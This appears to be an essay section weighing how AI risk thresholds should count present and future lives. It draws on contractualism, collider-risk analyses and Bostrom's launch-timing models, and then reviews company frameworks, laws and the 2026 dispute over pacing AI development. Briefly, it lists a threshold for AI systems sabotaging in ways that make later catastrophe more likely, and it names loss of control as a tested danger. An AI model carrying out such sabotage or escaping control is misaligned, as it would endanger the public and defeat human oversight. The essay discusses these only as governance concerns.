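Under contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is right if people can justify it to each other by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and many small complaints don't add up to a large one, so sparing a hundred people a headache can't justify letting one person die.

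In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran applies the theory to small risks. A pill would remove a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease from each of 100 million people. For the same money, doctors could almost certainly cure Arthur, who already has the disease. The pill would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but Arthur has a far stronger complaint than any one person with a 0.005% risk. If complaints depend on what each person can expect beforehand, the doctors should treat Arthur.

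If complaints depend on how things turn out, it matters whether the risks are independent. If they are, about 5,000 people will die without the pill, and their complaints outweigh Arthur's. But suppose the disease will kill either all 100 million people or none of them. Then all 100 million have a complaint about dying, but each complaint is discounted by 99.995% because the pill will probably make no difference, so Arthur's complaint again outweighs theirs.

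Extinction is all-or-nothing in the same way. Curran concludes that contractualism gives little support to most attempts to shape the far future, even if we simplify the longtermist's case by assuming that future people have the same kinds of complaint as living people and that population size stays fixed.

But the same argument also weakens protection for people now alive. If a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion of them, each person can object only to a 0.1% risk of death. A strict contractualist might therefore have to release the system to save one patient who would otherwise certainly die, even though the expected toll is eight million deaths.

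Curran illustrates the difficulty with a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of killing a city of ten million. The theory seems to require a government to treat one dying patient instead of protecting the city. Curran replies that the government can justify a whole programme of disaster prevention, because over many disasters it will almost certainly save somebody. That works for floods and earthquakes, but on Ord's figure of 10%, even a perfect programme for AI would probably turn out to have saved nobody. Curran also admits that a useless measure could be approved simply because it was part of a good programme.

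### Physicists and the end of the world

People had a similar argument about particle colliders long before anyone wrote an AI threshold. Some feared that a new collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would consume the Earth. Physicists calculated from the survival of the Moon and stars that the risk must be very low. One group's main upper bound on the risk was 2 in 100 million over ten years, which the group called safe.

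In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003), a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied that limit by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. The true risk may well have been zero, as accepted theory implied, but anyone who relies on a limit alone has to be willing to go ahead even if the risk equals that limit.

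Kent took a better standard from British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million per year. Scaling this to the world's population gives a limit of about 10^-15 per year for a catastrophe that kills everyone. Kent then included future generations by assuming that ten billion people are alive at any time for another billion years, or about 10^17 lives in total, which tightens the limit to 10^-22 per year.

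Kent's limit is very strict even when only people alive today are counted, and counting future people makes it ten million times stricter. The limit for people alive today allows six millionths of an expected death per year, a loss worth about $42 if a life is valued at $7 million. Kent accepts that it is partly fair to criticize this limit for leaving out an experiment's benefits. A cost-benefit test would allow a much higher risk for any useful research, so a regulator can set too strict a limit even without considering future generations.

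### When AI might save the living

Bostrom reaches the opposite extreme by including benefits that could be enormous. He supposes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligent AI could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, a launch with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy when

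(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

The 97% figure shows how much life expectancy leaves out. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. By the same calculation, a launch would be acceptable even if it were certain to kill 97% of people, provided the rest lived 1,400 years each. Few people would accept that. Readers of Bostrom's paper objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom agrees that concern for children is a reason to wait, but says that people also have a reason to hurry if they care about their elderly parents. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

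People alive today also have differing interests. Someone old or seriously ill gains more from an early launch than someone young and healthy, who will probably live long enough to benefit from a later, safer one. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours launching sooner.

Bostrom's more useful models let people choose when to launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety research saves more lives than ordinary illness and ageing take in that year. The middle column below gives his results when research cuts the remaining AI risk by 10% a year.

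The last column is a separate calculation for someone who cares only about preserving a vast future. It assumes a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe from other dangers until AI arrives safely and ends them.

| Risk of extinction if AI launches now | Best delay for people now alive | Best delay for a vast future |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 7 months |
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
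| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |

The difference arises because ageing kills individuals but doesn't endanger the species. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder likewise found that people who value their own survival should accept riskier launches than would be best for humanity as a whole.

These models concern when superintelligence becomes available, which a restriction on one ordinary system will rarely delay by much. But they show that C can be very large. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, so the million lives in the earlier examples equal about six days of deaths. If a mistaken restriction delayed the end of nearly all those deaths by a year, about 62 million more people would die. For a regulator who counts only the living, the break-even probability would then be about 1 in 130.

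However, a regulator shouldn't credit AI with every improvement that might happen in the meantime. In an earlier model, Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year, and found that fairly large risks could be worthwhile if AI also lowered death rates. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) added the possibility of growth without advanced AI, which weakened the case for accepting high risks. Similarly, if researchers would find a cure just as soon without the restricted system, the cure's benefits shouldn't count towards C, the cost of a false positive.

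## Who sets AI thresholds now, and on what grounds?

Developers write most of the capability thresholds now in use, mainly in words and usually without probabilities. Governments have mostly required companies to publish frameworks containing such thresholds. No actual regulator works like the one in the earlier examples, which has a formula, a figure for L and the power to restrict any system.

### How current thresholds describe harm

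Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains four thresholds:

- **Known types of weapon.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- **New weapons.** A well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need to develop a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
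- **Sabotage.** People rely heavily on the system, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, in a way nobody could reverse.
- **Automated research.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic lists "existential threats" in a footnote as one example of catastrophic risk. This is its closest reference to the loss of the future, and it gives no number of lives and no rule for weighing extinction against a smaller disaster.

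Other texts set a minimum size for the harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses the definition of severe harm given earlier, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets a much lower minimum.

| Text | Smallest harm that qualifies |
|---|---|
| California's law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
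| Anthropic's threshold for new weapons | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 |

Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act describes that risk in terms of public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Neither text includes a count of future lives.

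The qualifying harms are tiny compared with those in the earlier examples. If L is 5,000 deaths and a mistaken restriction causes a million deaths, the break-even probability is 99.5%, so a regulator would almost never restrict anything. Definitions like OpenAI's make more sense for less harmful measures. If an unnecessary safeguard does harm equivalent to five deaths, the break-even probability is about 1 in 1,000. Extinction also counts as severe harm under these definitions, but it gets no extra weight for the people who would never be born.

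In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the California and European rules. Its definition of systemic risk includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm." It would be hard to call a one-in-10-billion chance of anything material, so this wording gives the company no clear reason to act on most of the dangers that only a strong longtermist would act on.

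### The missing probabilities

These definitions describe how bad an outcome must be, but a threshold's strictness also depends on how likely the outcome must be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined whether companies state this likelihood. It scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

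One criterion was whether the company defined its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on this. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The researchers argue that a company without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine that level or tell when the company has raised it.

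The scores involve judgement and measure written commitments, which may be better or worse than what a company does. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. As the researchers acknowledge, low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 on every criterion would still have scored 54%.

Because of this gap, nobody in the dispute over future lives can tell from the texts how strict the thresholds are meant to be. A company that wanted to act at a risk of 1 in 8,000 could publish the same sentence about biological weapons as one that wanted to act at 1 in 10 billion.

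California's law may discourage developers from setting precise risk limits. It requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A limit of "no more than one chance in 10,000" would give prosecutors something definite to check, unlike a promise to keep risk "acceptable."

International safety standards don't provide the missing number either. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to a standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Everyone can accept this definition because it leaves open whether a person who is never born is harmed. Ziosi and colleagues sort the field's open problems into disagreements among scientists, conflicts with established risk management, and failures to carry out what experts already agree on. The question of whether to count future lives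 doesn't fit easily into any of these groups because more research or better procedures would not resolve it.

Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. Companies have continued to set capability thresholds without regulators. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether the company has assessed a risk adequately and what to do about it.

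### May a company act on its own values?

The objection from public justification concerned governments, which can force people to obey, whereas a developer that holds back its own model forces nobody. Suppose a company has a system that might speed up cancer research but has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing extinction. Its strongly longtermist directors decide not to release it because they count 10^16 future lives. A patient may think the directors are badly mistaken, but has no more right to the model than to a drug that a manufacturer abandoned for religious reasons. Other companies can still build a similar system, and investors who dislike the decision can sell their shares.

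The case for this freedom is weaker when nobody else can build the system, because the patient then loses as much as under a ban. It is weaker still if legislators turn a company's threshold into a rule for everyone, which is a realistic concern. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. A legislature that copied a threshold would have to justify it to the public, whatever the company's reasons for choosing it.

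If the directors release the system, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is 160,000. The company's users agreed to its terms of service, but most people at risk are not its customers and cannot avoid the danger by refusing to use the product. They can reasonably ask why the company should be allowed to expose them to it, even if they have no view about unborn people.

The company could answer that the system will probably save more than 160,000 lives among the same people. Those people could accept that reason if the evidence supports it. The company would find it much harder to justify the risk by appealing to the happy lives that AI might one day make possible across the galaxy. A company that released a dangerous system for the sake of those lives would impose a contested value on everyone else just as much as a government that banned a safe one.

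Coercion needs public justification partly because one party decides something important about other people's lives without their agreement. Exposing people to a risk of death does this too, which is a reply to the objection that public justification was designed for coercion and the company hasn't ordered anyone to do anything. People do constantly impose small risks on each other without asking permission, for example by driving, but societies make this acceptable through public rules about licences, speed and insurance. For AI, the companies that impose the risk have written most of the rules themselves.

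A lax threshold needs public justification at least as much as a strict one. The simplest arrangement would be for a public body to set the maximum acceptable risk and let companies set stricter limits. Anthropic partly agrees. It says the best way to apply its recommendations to the whole industry would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

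Until such a body exists, companies can at least let others check their decisions. Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, with some parts removed, and to share the complete version with at least 200 employees. It requires outside review if the report covers a model that has reached the automated-research threshold and omits information needed to judge the risk. Its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also request a review. These measures are a real safeguard, but they don't give the people exposed to the risk a vote.

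### Anthropic changes its commitment to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic separated the measures it would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should take, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

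Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risks were low, but the tests could not show that the risks were high either. A laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Second, American politics had moved towards competition and growth and away from safety rules. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strongest protections. The policy institute RAND had judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

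Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This danger is q in the two-sided formula, the added chance that a restriction itself leads to disaster. Someone who counts 10^16 future lives can therefore support a weaker commitment to pause for the same reason as someone who counts only the living. Anthropic did not give a number for q, so outsiders can't tell how large it would have to be to justify the change.

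The argument is reasonable for one company but risky as a general policy. If five developers each decide that their own system adds little danger because the other four will release theirs anyway, all five systems reach the public and nobody takes responsibility for the total risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that standards could weaken collectively in this way, since several companies measure their risks relative to their competitors'. OpenAI had made a similar change a year earlier, when it said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

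Anthropic kept some protection against using other companies' risks to excuse its own. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that other companies' systems already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. In April, it clarified that it also remained free to pause in any other circumstances. That freedom matters, but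 outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to pauses it has not committed to.

### The dispute over pacing

By the middle of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the government to impose rules that no company could adopt alone. In June he called for mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that developers should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up, and included serious economic disruption in its list of risks.

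These dangers mostly threaten people now alive, and the benefits Amodei describes would mostly go to them too. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and says that not building it would deprive humanity of such benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. His argument concerns both C and L in the break-even formula, and both consist largely of lives that could be lost within a few decades.

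Amodei proposed legislation at the end of November. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier generally. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. On the day Amodei published the proposals, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

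A 90-day wait is easy to defend without counting future people, even on assumptions that make delay look very harmful. Suppose AI will eventually end nearly all deaths from disease and ageing, and one wait postpones that by its full length. At about 170,000 deaths a day, a 60-day wait would lead to 10.2 million deaths and a 90-day wait to 15.3 million. With eight billion people alive, a wait saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.13 percentage points for 60 days, or 0.19 for 90. People who disagree about the probability of extinction can therefore disagree about whether to wait. Someone who puts the total risk at 10%, as Neel Nanda does, could easily believe that careful checks would reduce it by enough. Someone who puts it at 0.1% could not, since even removing the whole risk would save too few lives.

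VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often so established companies can keep out competitors.

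The charge resembles the earlier case of a developer that warned a regulator about its rival. It is a good reason to check Amodei's claims, but doesn't show they are false. The proposed rules would also bind Anthropic. A mandatory wait would slow the company with the strongest models, though if every developer had to wait equally long, the leader could keep its lead. A large company might be able to afford mandatory audits that would ruin a small one. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, and Congress could test the charge by checking whether the company supports writing such an exemption into law.

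Suspicion of the companies doesn't always lead people to oppose regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Sacks and Karpf both distrust Amodei's position, but Karpf's worry is a reason for independent rules. It is also close to the legitimacy objection, since it concerns who has the right to decide, whichever threshold is correct.

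Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement because the United States is not that far ahead of China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. Amodei could answer that the pause might end with China in front. The argument depends on how long it will take to make advanced AI safe and what China would do. Counting future lives would raise the stakes on both sides but would not answer either question.

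*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported in September that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported in December that Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### Do future lives influence thresholds at all?

Official texts don't mention future lives, but that doesn't show what their writers believe. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to defend policies by citing their benefits to people now alive. A longtermist who took that advice would write about pandemics and cyberattacks, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The phrase "existential threats" is weak evidence either way, since people who care only about those now alive also fear extinction.

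The companies' behaviour is slightly better evidence than their policy texts. A developer who put 10^16 future lives into the one-sided formula would have to withhold every model, because no present test could show that the danger was small enough. Anthropic was plainly not applying that formula, because it kept releasing models after it could no longer argue strongly that their biological risks were low, and relied on safeguards to reduce the danger. But a longtermist who used the two-sided formula might have made the same decision, for fear of leaving less careful companies in the lead. So neither the texts nor the releases rule out that astronomical stakes influenced some of the people who wrote the policies.

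Most explicit arguments that rely on 10^16 or more future lives appear in philosophy papers and in criticism of them. The official thresholds concern dangers that would justify precautions for the sake of people now alive, and the main participants in the 2026 dispute disagree about how likely those dangers are, who would profit from the rules and whether a pause would work. Anthropic, for example, hasn't based its weapons threshold on a tiny chance of saving a vast future population, so the Pascal's mugging objection doesn't apply to it.

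That could change if regulators took up Koessler and colleagues' proposal and stated how much risk they would accept. To choose a maximum probability of extinction, they would have to decide whether to count the loss as eight billion lives or far more. The companies and the public could then ask them to defend the figure.
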